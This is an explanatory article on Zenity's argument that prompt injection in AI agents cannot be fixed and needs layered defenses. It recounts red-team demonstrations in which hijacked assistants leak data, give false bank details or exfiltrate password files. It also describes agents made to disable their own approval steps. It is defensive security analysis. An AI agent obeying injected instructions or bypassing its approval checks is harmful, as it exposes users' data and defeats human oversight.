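# Zenity's argument that prompt injection cannot be solved and that AI agents need defense in depth

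## Prompt injection, AI agents and Zenity's demonstrations

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes a model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user or developer wants. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, an archive on his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison classes it as an attack on applications built on top of models. A model alone only produces text, so how much harm an injection does depends on what the surrounding software does with that text.

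Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Israeli security company Zenity, argues that vulnerability to prompt injection is inherent in AI agents and that companies should plan for attackers to hijack some of their agents. Bargury recommends defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection that fail in different ways, so that one failure does not expose everything. The argument rests partly on how language models work and partly on a series of public demonstrations that began in 2024.

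### How text becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act for a user. Krebs on Security (2026) described agents as autonomous programs with access to a user's computer, files and online services, and noted that they blur the line between data and code.

That blurring comes from the way an agent runs. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. If the request calls for outside information, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model already has. The model then processes everything again and either calls another tool or answers. Instructions, request and fetched documents all reach it as one stream of text, and models are poor at keeping the parts separate. SC Media's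 *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Rebecca Lynch, a security researcher at Nvidia, said at the 2025 Black Hat security conference that many models, perhaps all, have trouble telling prompts from data.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads while working. For example, a developer might tell an email assistant to keep every summary to three sentences, and a user might ask it to summarize a florist's message about a delivery. If the florist has added a line asking for any summary to rhyme, and the assistant writes a rhyming summary, the injection has succeeded. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a user who talks the assistant out of its three-sentence limit against the developer's wishes.

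Indirect injection is the bigger worry for a company because anyone who can send an email can attack, and the victim only has to use the assistant normally. The possible damage depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only summarize can still mislead its user, which is serious if the email concerns a bank account. If it can also search files and send messages, it could send private documents to the attacker. A person might stop and check first. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a drive-through worker who is told to hand over all the money and asks the boss, whereas a model "will just make the call".

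Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it works without the victim making a mistake, such as clicking a link. The florist's limerick qualifies because asking for a summary of an email is not a mistake.

### What Zenity sells

Bargury and Ben Kliger, the chief executive, founded Zenity in 2021 after working together on security products at Microsoft. The company sells a platform that monitors AI agents inside an organization and can block or change their actions before they happen. On August 3, 2026, it announced a $125 million funding round led by the investment firm Norwest (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*). That brought its total funding to about $185 million, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*. Kliger told Calcalist that annual revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars and had tripled in each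 of the past two years.

Zenity has a commercial interest in Bargury's argument, because if model makers cannot fix prompt injection, their customers need other protection, which Zenity sells. The company is open about the link between its research and its sales. Kliger said the lab's work "directly feeds back into our product", and Zenity's (2026) summary of its research at that year's Black Hat ends by inviting readers to book a demo. Microsoft is a frequent target of the research, but it also has a financial tie to Zenity. In a press release about an earlier funding round, Zenity (2024) named Microsoft's venture arm, M12, as a recent strategic investor.

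None of this makes the demonstrations false, but it is a reason to follow the vendors' responses closely. A vendor that patches a flaw and pays the finder confirms the flaw even though it would rather not.

### Microsoft Copilot, August 2024

Bargury gave two talks at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas in August 2024. The first showed how developers using Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots and agents, could unwittingly build bots that leak data. The second, "Living off Microsoft Copilot", covered the assistant in Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software.

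*Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes five demonstrations, some more relevant to prompt injection than others. Several assumed that the attacker had already broken into an employee's email account. The attacker could then use Copilot to do damage faster, by finding sensitive files or by imitating the employee's writing style in malicious messages to colleagues. This is a real problem, but it is closer to misuse of a compromised account than to prompt injection.

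Two other scenarios needed no stolen account. In one, an employee asked Copilot for a trusted business partner's bank details and received the attacker's. In the other, Copilot directed the user to a phishing site, a page designed to steal passwords. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* also includes a demonstration in which Copilot found sensitive information, analyzed it and sent it to the attacker.

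Bargury compared these results to remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on someone else's computer. Copilot was not running code, but it was following an outsider's instructions with the victim's access. Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response said the company appreciated the findings and was working with Bargury on them. Bargury gave Microsoft some credit, telling Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that the research had found ten separate security mechanisms inside Copilot, but the attacks had worked despite them.

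### AgentFlayer, August 2025

A year later, Bargury returned to Black Hat with a colleague, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, and demonstrated attacks on a wider set of targets. Zenity called the attacks AgentFlayer. The products could now do more than answer questions, but SC Media quoted Bargury as saying that since the previous year "they've changed — but they're not better."

Bargury's newsletter issue *Pwn the Enterprise* listed the results by product that week. One of the products, Cursor, is an AI coding tool that Zenity tested while it was connected to Jira, a system for tracking support requests and bugs. Another, Einstein, is the assistant inside Salesforce, which many companies use to keep customer records. The table combines Bargury's list with the vendors' statements to SecurityWeek, reported in *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

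| Product | What the attacker gained | Click needed? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected to Google Drive | Control of the victim's current and future conversations, plus access to the victim's Drive | No | OpenAI blocked the demonstrated attack and paid a $1,111 bounty |
| Copilot Studio agents open to the internet | The data an agent could reach and the use of its tools | No | Microsoft blocked the demonstrated attack and paid an $8,000 bounty |
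| Cursor, connected to Jira | Passwords and keys from a developer's machine | No | Cursor called it a known issue and advised users to vet their connections; ticket closed |
| Salesforce Einstein | The ability to reroute a company's customer email through the attacker's server | No | Salesforce closed the ticket; it later said it had fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Control over what Gemini told the user, including false bank details | Yes | Ticket closed; Google later said new defenses fixed this type of issue |
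| Microsoft Copilot | The same as for Gemini | Yes | Ticket closed, according to Bargury |

The "No" entries cover two different situations. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* page defines zero-click as "no user interaction", and the Copilot Studio attack fits that definition because the agent answered incoming email without any action by an employee. The ChatGPT attack does not quite fit. According to SecurityWeek, it began when the victim asked ChatGPT to process a file that the attacker had shared. Similarly, a developer had to ask Cursor about Jira tickets, and a sales representative had to ask Einstein about customer cases. These were everyday requests, so the attacks still count as zero-click in the sense that they required no mistake by the user.

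Sharbat's Copilot Studio target was not McKinsey's own agent but a clone that Zenity had modeled on a customer-service agent used by the consulting firm. The clone disclosed the contents of a customer database. Sharbat blamed the design of such agents, which often have one filter on what comes in and another on what goes out, but nothing between the model and its tools. The Cursor demonstration assumed that the developer had switched on a mode in which the tool acts without asking for approval at each step. Cursor's safeguards blocked the first, plain request for secret keys, but Zenity's Marina Simakov then found a way around them.

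The two bounties OpenAI and Microsoft paid are good evidence that the hijacks worked. Bargury said only that the fixes stopped the injection Zenity had used, because he believes blocking one prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place.

Accounts of how Salesforce handled its flaw appear to conflict. Bargury listed Salesforce's ticket as closed after more than 90 days and did not mention a fix. SecurityWeek's original article reported that, according to Zenity, every vendor except those of ChatGPT and Copilot Studio had marked its flaw "won't fix". Salesforce then told SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue" on July 11, nearly four weeks before the talk.

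The Salesforce reply that Bargury published resolves most of this. Salesforce said that its engineers already knew of the flaw and were working on it, that it gives no timelines for fixes, and that it was closing the case unless Zenity had further questions. It therefore stopped corresponding with Zenity but kept working on the fix. Both statements can be true, and probably nobody told Bargury when the fix went in. "Won't fix" was a poor description of Salesforce's reply. Zenity has a fair complaint about not being kept informed, but Salesforce says the Einstein attack that Zenity showed in August no longer worked.

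Google responded by pointing to its new layered defenses. It also told SecurityWeek that prompt injection was still largely confined to academic research into hypothetical attacks, and that criminals rarely used it.

### From RSAC 2026 to attacks in the wild

On March 23, 2026, Bargury presented the argument at RSAC, a large annual security conference in San Francisco, in a talk called "Your AI Agents Are My Minions". According to Zenity's *RSA Conference 2026* page, the talk would show zero-click attacks, from first access to real damage, on most of the leading workplace assistants. The page named ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Einstein, along with the custom agents that companies build on them. The claim about Gemini was stronger than the year before, when Bargury had listed the attack as needing a click. The talk would also give advice on hard boundaries, which are limits that ordinary software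 enforces regardless of the model's output.

That August Zenity moved on to browsers with built-in agents, among them Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Zenity said some vendors patched quickly, while others regarded the behavior as intended. By then many others were finding such flaws. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July.

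Zenity's staged attacks showed convincingly that the products in the table could be hijacked, but not how often hijacks happen, because Zenity picked the products and the settings, and a demonstration only has to work once. In 2025, Bargury's team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet, as well as hundreds of mailboxes and web forms that automatically fed outsiders' messages into Jira or Salesforce. A stranger could use these to put text in front of an agent, but the counts don't measure how many agents would have obeyed, or how many had already obeyed a criminal. Lazzaro had similarly cautioned in 2024 that the Copilot demonstrations were not evidence that hackers were widely using such attacks.

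Google's remark that criminals rarely use prompt injection is now out of date. In July 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Zenity also found a live campaign that used skills, downloadable add-ons that teach an agent new tasks, to steal passwords and keys from developers' machines. The software companies Vercel and GitHub removed the listings within hours of hearing about the campaign, but by then the affected family of skills had passed a million installs. That figure covers every install across the family, so it doesn't show how many machines had passwords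 stolen.

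## Why Bargury says prompt injection cannot be fixed

In April 2025, four months before the AgentFlayer talk, Bargury wrote that "prompt injection can't be fixed" in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on the personal blog mbgsec. Bargury still held this view in March 2026, when Zenity disclosed a family of flaws in AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. The flaws could give an attacker a user's local files and password vault, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). According to intelligibberish's *PleaseFix* (2026), Bargury said "This is not a bug" and called it an "inherent vulnerability".

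The argument behind this has three premises, spread over several posts:

1. A language model processes instructions and data together, and nobody can trace which text caused which action.
2. The protections that vendors build into models are statistical, so some input will always get past them.
3. Attackers can rephrase a blocked attack and try again.

If all three hold, blocking a particular prompt stops that prompt and leaves the weakness where it was.

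### Instructions and data in one stream

Bargury's fullest statement of the argument is Zenity Labs' July 2025 essay *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which first appeared on mbgsec. It starts with taint analysis, a technique engineers use to check ordinary software. They mark every point where outside text enters a program and every point where the program could do something dangerous with it, such as run a database command. A tool then searches the code for any path between the two where the program doesn't first make the text safe.

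Nobody can draw such a map for a language model. If an agent reads a document and then searches the web, the logs show both events in order, but not whether something in the document triggered the search or whether private details from the document ended up in the search terms.

Other specialists describe the problem in much the same way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel told that conference in 2026 that no reliable mechanism gives the developer's text more authority than a stranger's. Fogel contributes to OWASP, which publishes security guidance, but works for a security vendor. David C agrees, and is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that does not sell security products. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025, traces the problem to how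 a model works: it only ever predicts the next token, a short chunk of text.

### Protections that work most of the time

Vendors have tried to make models tell the difference anyway. They train models to resist planted commands, add warnings to the system instructions, and run fetched documents through a classifier, a separate model that looks for attacks. Bargury calls these protections "soft boundaries", limits that depend on a model's judgment. They do stop some attacks. In one of Bargury's tests, ChatGPT refused to follow an instruction in a Google Drive document to save a malicious memory. Bargury still considers soft boundaries inadequate because "Hackers don't care about what happens most of the time."

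Soft boundaries also fail differently from ordinary software. An attacker who gets past a hard boundary has exploited a programming mistake, which a programmer can correct. When an attacker gets past a soft boundary, the model has done what it always does, producing a likely continuation of the text it is given, so there is no faulty line of code to change. More training makes the weak spots rarer, but according to Schneier on Security, training is oriented toward the average case, while security depends on extreme outliers.

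Willison made a similar case three years before Bargury. A 2022 post in Willison's *Series* on prompt injection, titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI", responds to what was already one of the most common proposals, using additional AI to stop attacks on the first model. The added model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can target both models. *Unpacking Prompt Injection* (Williams, 2026) quotes Willison's later complaint that the industry was slow to see prompt injection as "an inherent property of how these models work".

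A statistical protection could fail often or almost never, though. A classifier that missed one attack in a trillion would still be statistical, and few companies would worry about it. Bargury's argument therefore depends heavily on what attackers can gain by trying again.

### The arithmetic of retries

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against a defense that stops 99% of attacks has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A defense that stops 99.9% cuts this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

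Independence is a strong assumption. If 1% of companies fall to every attack and the other 99% fall to none, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but trying the same company 100 times is no better than trying it once.

Real systems lie between these extremes. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with what it considered very strong attacks, and a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Making 100 attempts therefore helped much less than the formula predicts, but it still raised the attacker's chance of success from about one in 20 to better than even.

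Detection lowers the odds further. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the company notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and who keeps trying until they get in or are shut out, will get in only about 9% of the time. This is one reason David C recommends detailed logging. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can expose them while they are refining it.

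Detection is much less useful if attackers can practice elsewhere. Zenity's Sharbat, for example, attacked a clone of McKinsey's agent instead of the real one, and a criminal can practice on a personal subscription to the same assistant the victim uses. Attackers who don't care which company they breach can also spread their attempts over thousands of companies, so that each company sees only one.

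### SQL injection, malware and persuasion

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, an attacker can type something that the database will run. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

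Bargury contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection because a model can't keep code and data apart the way other software can. David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. The contrast is accurate for today's models, but that doesn't prove nobody will find such a fix. Even a good fix can take a long time to spread. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked only around 2010.

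Bargury prefers to compare prompt injection to malware. Any general-purpose computer that can run new programs can run harmful ones, and nobody expects Microsoft or Apple to "fix" malware permanently. Companies assume they will encounter some. Bargury wants them to think about agents the same way, and praised the advice to "assume prompt injection" that SC Media reported from Black Hat in 2025.

The comparison with malware helps companies know what to expect, but it is less useful for deciding what researchers should publish. As Bargury acknowledges, defenders often share the hash of a new piece of malware, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact file and that nobody can turn back into the program. A prompt's hash would be almost useless, because changing a single word changes the hash. To warn others about a prompt, a researcher has to reveal something close to the prompt itself, and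 attackers can copy that.

Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, reports that Zenity's researchers were making a third comparison around the time of Bargury's RSAC talk in March 2026, arguing that people should think of prompt injection as persuasion. The notes describe the agents as "gullible". Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. Schneier (2025), in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, describes a University of Pennsylvania study that tried seven human persuasion techniques on a 2024 OpenAI model to get it to insult the user or explain how to make the anesthetic lidocaine. But the persuader was the user, so the study tested direct requests and not instructions hidden in a document. Schneier on Security also describes current models as "far more gullible than people".

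Persuasion is probably the most useful comparison to prompt injection for a manager. A good liar can fool some employees, so companies require a second signature on large payments instead of looking for staff who can never be fooled. The comparison is less useful for understanding how attacks work, because a model doesn't understand text the way a person does, and an attack that looks like nonsense to a human reader may still succeed.

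### A new name and a different rule for disclosure

Bargury thinks the name "prompt injection" has begun to do harm. *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection*, published on mbgsec, credits Willison's term with getting AI researchers to work on separating trusted from untrusted text, and with showing security teams that the problem was theirs to deal with. But the term also encourages them to wait for a fix like the one for SQL injection. It also suggests that a model behaves well until bad text gets in, whereas Bargury argues that models never reliably follow instructions and that attackers could also plant traps in their training data.

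Bargury prefers the term "AI hijacking", or "AIjacking", which describes the outcome, in which an attacker controls the agent and can use its access and tools. This makes it clearer what a company stands to lose. "Prompt injection" is still useful because it is narrower, and a malicious email calls for different defenses from a trap in the training data. Bargury also overstates the case against models' obedience. The assistant that put the florist's message into rhyme followed instructions quite well, and the problem was the source of some of those instructions, the florist.

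The argument leads Bargury to an unusual position on disclosure. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to repair it before publishing. Bargury supports this for flaws in an agent's architecture, such as a connection between tools that the vendor didn't realize was risky, because the vendor can change the design. But Bargury wants researchers to publish successful prompts openly, because blocking one prompt and announcing a fix gives users a false sense of security. According to the mbgsec post, another working prompt often turns up the same day, and public examples help customers judge the risk and put pressure on vendors.

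Zenity's experience with Microsoft supports part of this. In August 2025 Bargury reported in *Pwn the Enterprise* that attacks from the previous year's Copilot talk still worked with a calendar entry in place of an email. But blocking a known prompt does protect users from criminals who can copy an attack but not invent one, and early publication helps those criminals. Zenity has been more cautious than the post might suggest. It reported the AgentFlayer attacks to the vendors before the talk, in several cases by more than 90 days.

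Two other security researchers disagreed that November over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability at all. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argued that about 95% of the time it is only the way an attack is delivered. If a malicious email can make an assistant send private information to a stranger, the vulnerability is that the application sends messages without asking the user, and the developer can fix it by adding an approval step. Thacker, who finds bugs for rewards, also complained that companies were rejecting reports as duplicates because they all mentioned prompt injection, even when the bugs needed different fixes. The other 5% are cases where the model's judgment is the product. If an attacker can get an assistant that reviews security logs to ignore a break-in, an approval step won't help, and the only sure remedy is for a person to check everything again.

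Miessler (2025) replied a day later in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* with an analogy about the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. In the analogy, being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even though the job requires it, and calling it one encourages people to think of alternatives. Miessler argued that treating a model's confusion of instructions and data as a vulnerability might similarly lead someone to a better architecture, perhaps one with signed instructions.

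Thacker and Miessler disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Thacker accepts that injection may be unavoidable, and Miessler accepts that a bug bounty report may need to demonstrate a specific attack and its effects. Bargury agrees with Thacker that reports should concern the architecture, and with Miessler that the underlying weakness is in the model. Miessler's warning still applies to Bargury, because people who believe a weakness is permanent may stop looking for ways to remove it.

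### How strong is "cannot"?

"Cannot be fixed" could mean that nobody has fixed prompt injection yet, that attacks will always succeed some of the time, or that a fix is provably impossible.

There is strong evidence that nobody has fixed prompt injection yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defenses had reported near-zero attack success rates, but their developers had typically tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not designed for that defense. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rates rose above 90% for most of them. Against two defenses that try to keep a model on the user's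 task by marking or repeating trusted text, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately made these tests hard by assuming that attackers had large amounts of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also tested each defense separately, so the results don't show how well several would work together. Still, the results make it difficult to trust any vendor that reports only how its product handles past attacks. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

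The claim that attacks will always succeed some of the time is a prediction, and the NCSC post makes it cautiously, calling it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The post isn't entirely separate from the researchers who make this argument, since it thanks Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who has published many such attacks, for discussions.

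Recent measurements show progress, but it varies widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the coding attempts were independent, 200 failures in a row would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

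Newer models have done better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

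Bargury acknowledges this trend and gives what may be the best argument against his claim that prompt injection cannot be fixed. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a sufficiently capable system might enforce a soft boundary strictly. It might recognize, as a competent human assistant would, that a florist shouldn't set the style of a summary. Bargury raises this possibility with some sarcasm ("Do you feel the AGI?") and doesn't answer it in detail. One answer is that attackers will have better AI too. Kate Holterhoff, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, told Williams that defenders and attackers were already in an arms race, with both using language models. Even if a more capable model is safer than its predecessors, it might still not be safe enough to send payments unsupervised.

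Bargury doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. The essay claims that "There will always be a counter-example" because models are statistical, but a statistical system could in principle fail so rarely that no attacker would ever find the failure. The premises also concern what happens inside a model, so they don't rule out using ordinary software around the model to block a harmful action even after an injection has succeeded.

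## How to limit what a hijacked agent can do

Even if attackers can always get some text past the model, a company can still limit what the agent does next.

### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury's July 2025 essay for Zenity Labs compares soft and hard boundaries by what they rest on, where they apply and how they fail.

Soft boundaries, such as safety training and classifiers, depend on a model's judgment. They can be used almost anywhere, because a model can read text from any source, but Bargury argues that some malicious input will always get past them.

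A hard boundary uses ordinary software to make an action impossible. One of Bargury's examples is a virtual machine, which confines a program to a simulated computer. Hard boundaries work best inside a single closed system, because their builders need to know every route to what they are protecting. For example, Amazon's cloud customers can set a rule that a file store must never be reachable from the public internet, and a tool checks every possible path. A hard boundary fails when the software has a bug.

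Nobody knows how to put a hard boundary inside a language model, but Bargury points out that the model is only one part of the product. Suppose the florist's message tricks an email assistant into trying to forward the user's bank statements. The software that runs the assistant's tools can still block attachments from being sent outside the company, so the florist doesn't get the statements even though the model was completely fooled.

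Bargury says that only strict control of data flow had kept Zenity's testers from achieving zero-click attacks. The essay gives three examples from products of the time. Salesforce Einstein displayed customer records on the screen without having the model read them, so instructions hidden in a record could not reach the model. Microsoft Copilot did not display certain web images, which attackers can use to carry data out. ChatGPT checked an image's address before loading it. After each example, Bargury adds that the protection lasts only "until someone finds a bypass."

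All three products were still vulnerable. Zenity demonstrated its hijack of Einstein the next month. According to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), Johann Rehberger showed on August 1 that ChatGPT's list of approved addresses was so broad that an attacker could use it to steal a user's chat history. Bargury's links for an October talk, *Make Real Progress In Security From AI*, include Aim Labs' bypass of Copilot's image filter and Noma's bypass of a filter in Salesforce's Agentforce. A boundary that is hard in Bargury's sense can still be badly built. The Agentforce filter, for example, trusted a web domain that had expired, so Noma's researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected its list of trusted domains.

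### Perplexity Comet

The best-documented example of a vendor adding a hard boundary is Perplexity's repair of its AI browser, Comet. In the attack that Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes, a user asked Comet to accept a meeting invitation from an attacker. Comet then searched the user's computer, opened a file of passwords and sent the contents to the attacker's server. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after sending the data, and in another it gave no warning.

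Like any browser, Comet could open files on the user's computer, but it was supposed to do so only when the user wanted. This was a soft boundary because the model decided what the user wanted. Zenity refined the invitation on its own accounts until it worked reliably.

Zenity reported the flaw on October 22, 2025. On January 23, 2026, Perplexity issued a fix in the browser's code that blocked the agent from local files but still let users open them. On January 27, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but found that the agent could still reach the files through a different form of address. Perplexity started work on this gap the same day and issued a second patch on February 11. Zenity confirmed the patch two days later. According to a post on Zenity's company blog, Perplexity patched the gap the day Zenity reported it, but according to the Labs timeline, the patch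 took 15 days.

The gap was an ordinary programming mistake. Perplexity's engineers had missed one way of writing an address. Zenity found the gap, and a patch closed it for every user, regardless of what an attacker might write.

However, the block covers only local files, so it would not by itself stop a hijacked Comet from misusing a website where the user is logged in. Zenity also disclosed a separate attack on users' 1Password vaults and said Perplexity had addressed the underlying browser problem before publication.

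Perplexity also made Comet stricter about asking users to confirm sensitive actions. Zenity Labs classes this as a soft boundary, presumably because the agent still judges when to ask. Even if software requires confirmation every time, the user may not read the request. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a normal approval request, and only 13.6% of testers refused it.

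### Zenity's order of defense

Bargury's essay doesn't offer a full program, and its last section, "The Solution", breaks off mid-sentence, presumably as a joke. Zenity's company blog is more specific. It advises companies to list what each agent can do and access, then decide which abilities are too dangerous to leave to a model. Likely candidates are opening files, connecting to outside networks, using passwords and running code. The blog recommends removing or restricting these in software before adding guardrails and monitoring for what remains.

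A company whose customer-service agent issues refunds could set a maximum refund in ordinary software, and that limit would hold even if an attacker hijacked the agent. The attacker could still make the agent issue hundreds of small refunds to the same person, but monitoring might catch that.

Soft boundaries can prevent attacks, as one did when ChatGPT refused to save Bargury's malicious memory, so Zenity oversimplifies when it describes hard boundaries as prevention and guardrails as detection. Its argument that the layers should fail in different ways is stronger. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but they would still miss 10% if the same messages fooled all three. Filters built on similar language models may well share weaknesses, whereas a block on local files still works when a message fools the model.

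Whether a block by Zenity's own platform is a hard boundary depends on what triggers it. If an administrator forbids agents to email files outside the company, and Zenity's software checks every message against that rule, the boundary is hard. It is soft if the platform blocks a message because a classifier flags it as suspicious, and Bargury's criticism of guardrails then applies to Zenity too. Customers should therefore ask which blocks depend on a model and whether an agent can act without going through the platform.

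An outside security company can't make some repairs, such as Perplexity's change to Comet's code. Zenity deserves some credit for advice that puts monitoring, which it sells, after changes that customers or vendors may have to make themselves.

### What hard boundaries cost

Bargury concedes that hard boundaries make agents less useful, and compares setting them to a surgeon removing a whole organ out of caution. For example, a browser agent that can't open local files can't help the user fill in a form from a local document. Bargury also complains that vendors were dropping such limits under market pressure. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links that Copilot generated, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental product. According to Bargury, all these limits were gone by July 2025.

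Vendors have also restricted their agents. Brave deliberately limited its assistant Leo for security, in an example from Bargury's October links. In July 2026 Anthropic tightened a rule about which web pages Claude could open. The rule had allowed addresses that the user typed or a search returned, along with links on pages Claude had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched, according to Willison. This closed the gap, but people do much of their browsing by following links.

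### Willison's lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) offers designers a simpler rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove, and welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it restricts that channel without relying on a model.

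Willison and Bargury agree that guardrails aren't enough. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a failing grade in web security.

Zenity and Willison differ more on the value of adding layers. In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers learn from Victorian builders, who made up for unreliable iron by building in redundancy. Willison objected that an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, will deliberately look for the 1% of cases that get through. He considers removing part of the trifecta the only reliable protection against data theft. Zenity agrees that restrictions come first, but gives the softer layers a larger role.

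Many people now connect tools from different companies to one agent, and no single vendor controls the combination. Willison tells these users to avoid the trifecta themselves. That is a lot to expect, and Willison has said that users of the note-taking product Notion are unlikely to understand the threat when they switch on such connections.

The trifecta concerns only data theft, so it is narrower than Bargury's idea of AI hijacking. In Zenity's 2024 demonstration, Copilot gave an employee an attacker's bank details in place of a business partner's. The attack did not require any data to leave the company, so cutting off the outgoing channel would not have helped.

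### Rehberger on trusting model output

In August 2025, Rehberger ran a project whose stated aims were to raise awareness of prompt injection and of over-reliance on model output, and to expose vendors that don't respond to reports (Embrace the Red, *The Month of AI Bugs*, 2025). Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on more than a dozen products, most of them coding agents such as Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

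Rehberger coined the term "AI Kill Chain" for a pattern in many of these attacks. An injection turns the agent into a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it, and the agent's tools then run automatically. Asking a person for approval is supposed to break the chain, but several agents could be made to switch off their own approval step, so that step is a hard boundary only if the agent can't change the setting that controls it.

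Vendors fixed many of the flaws but left others open past the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed. Willison's impression was that most of the open flaws couldn't be fixed without making the product much less useful, a drawback that Bargury also describes.

In December 2025 Rehberger offered another explanation for weak limits, the "normalization of deviance". Diane Vaughan's phrase, often applied to the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster, describes how an organization skips a precaution, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal. In passages quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger argues that AI vendors are doing this when they let agents act on unreliable output and gradually drop human oversight. Bargury puts more of the blame on competition. If Rehberger is right, a company could fall into the habit even without competitors, because it hasn't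 yet noticed an attack.

The two explanations can both be true, and a change to Claude Code in August 2026 shows why it is hard to know when to relax precautions. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study of human testers. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but wanted more independent confirmation.

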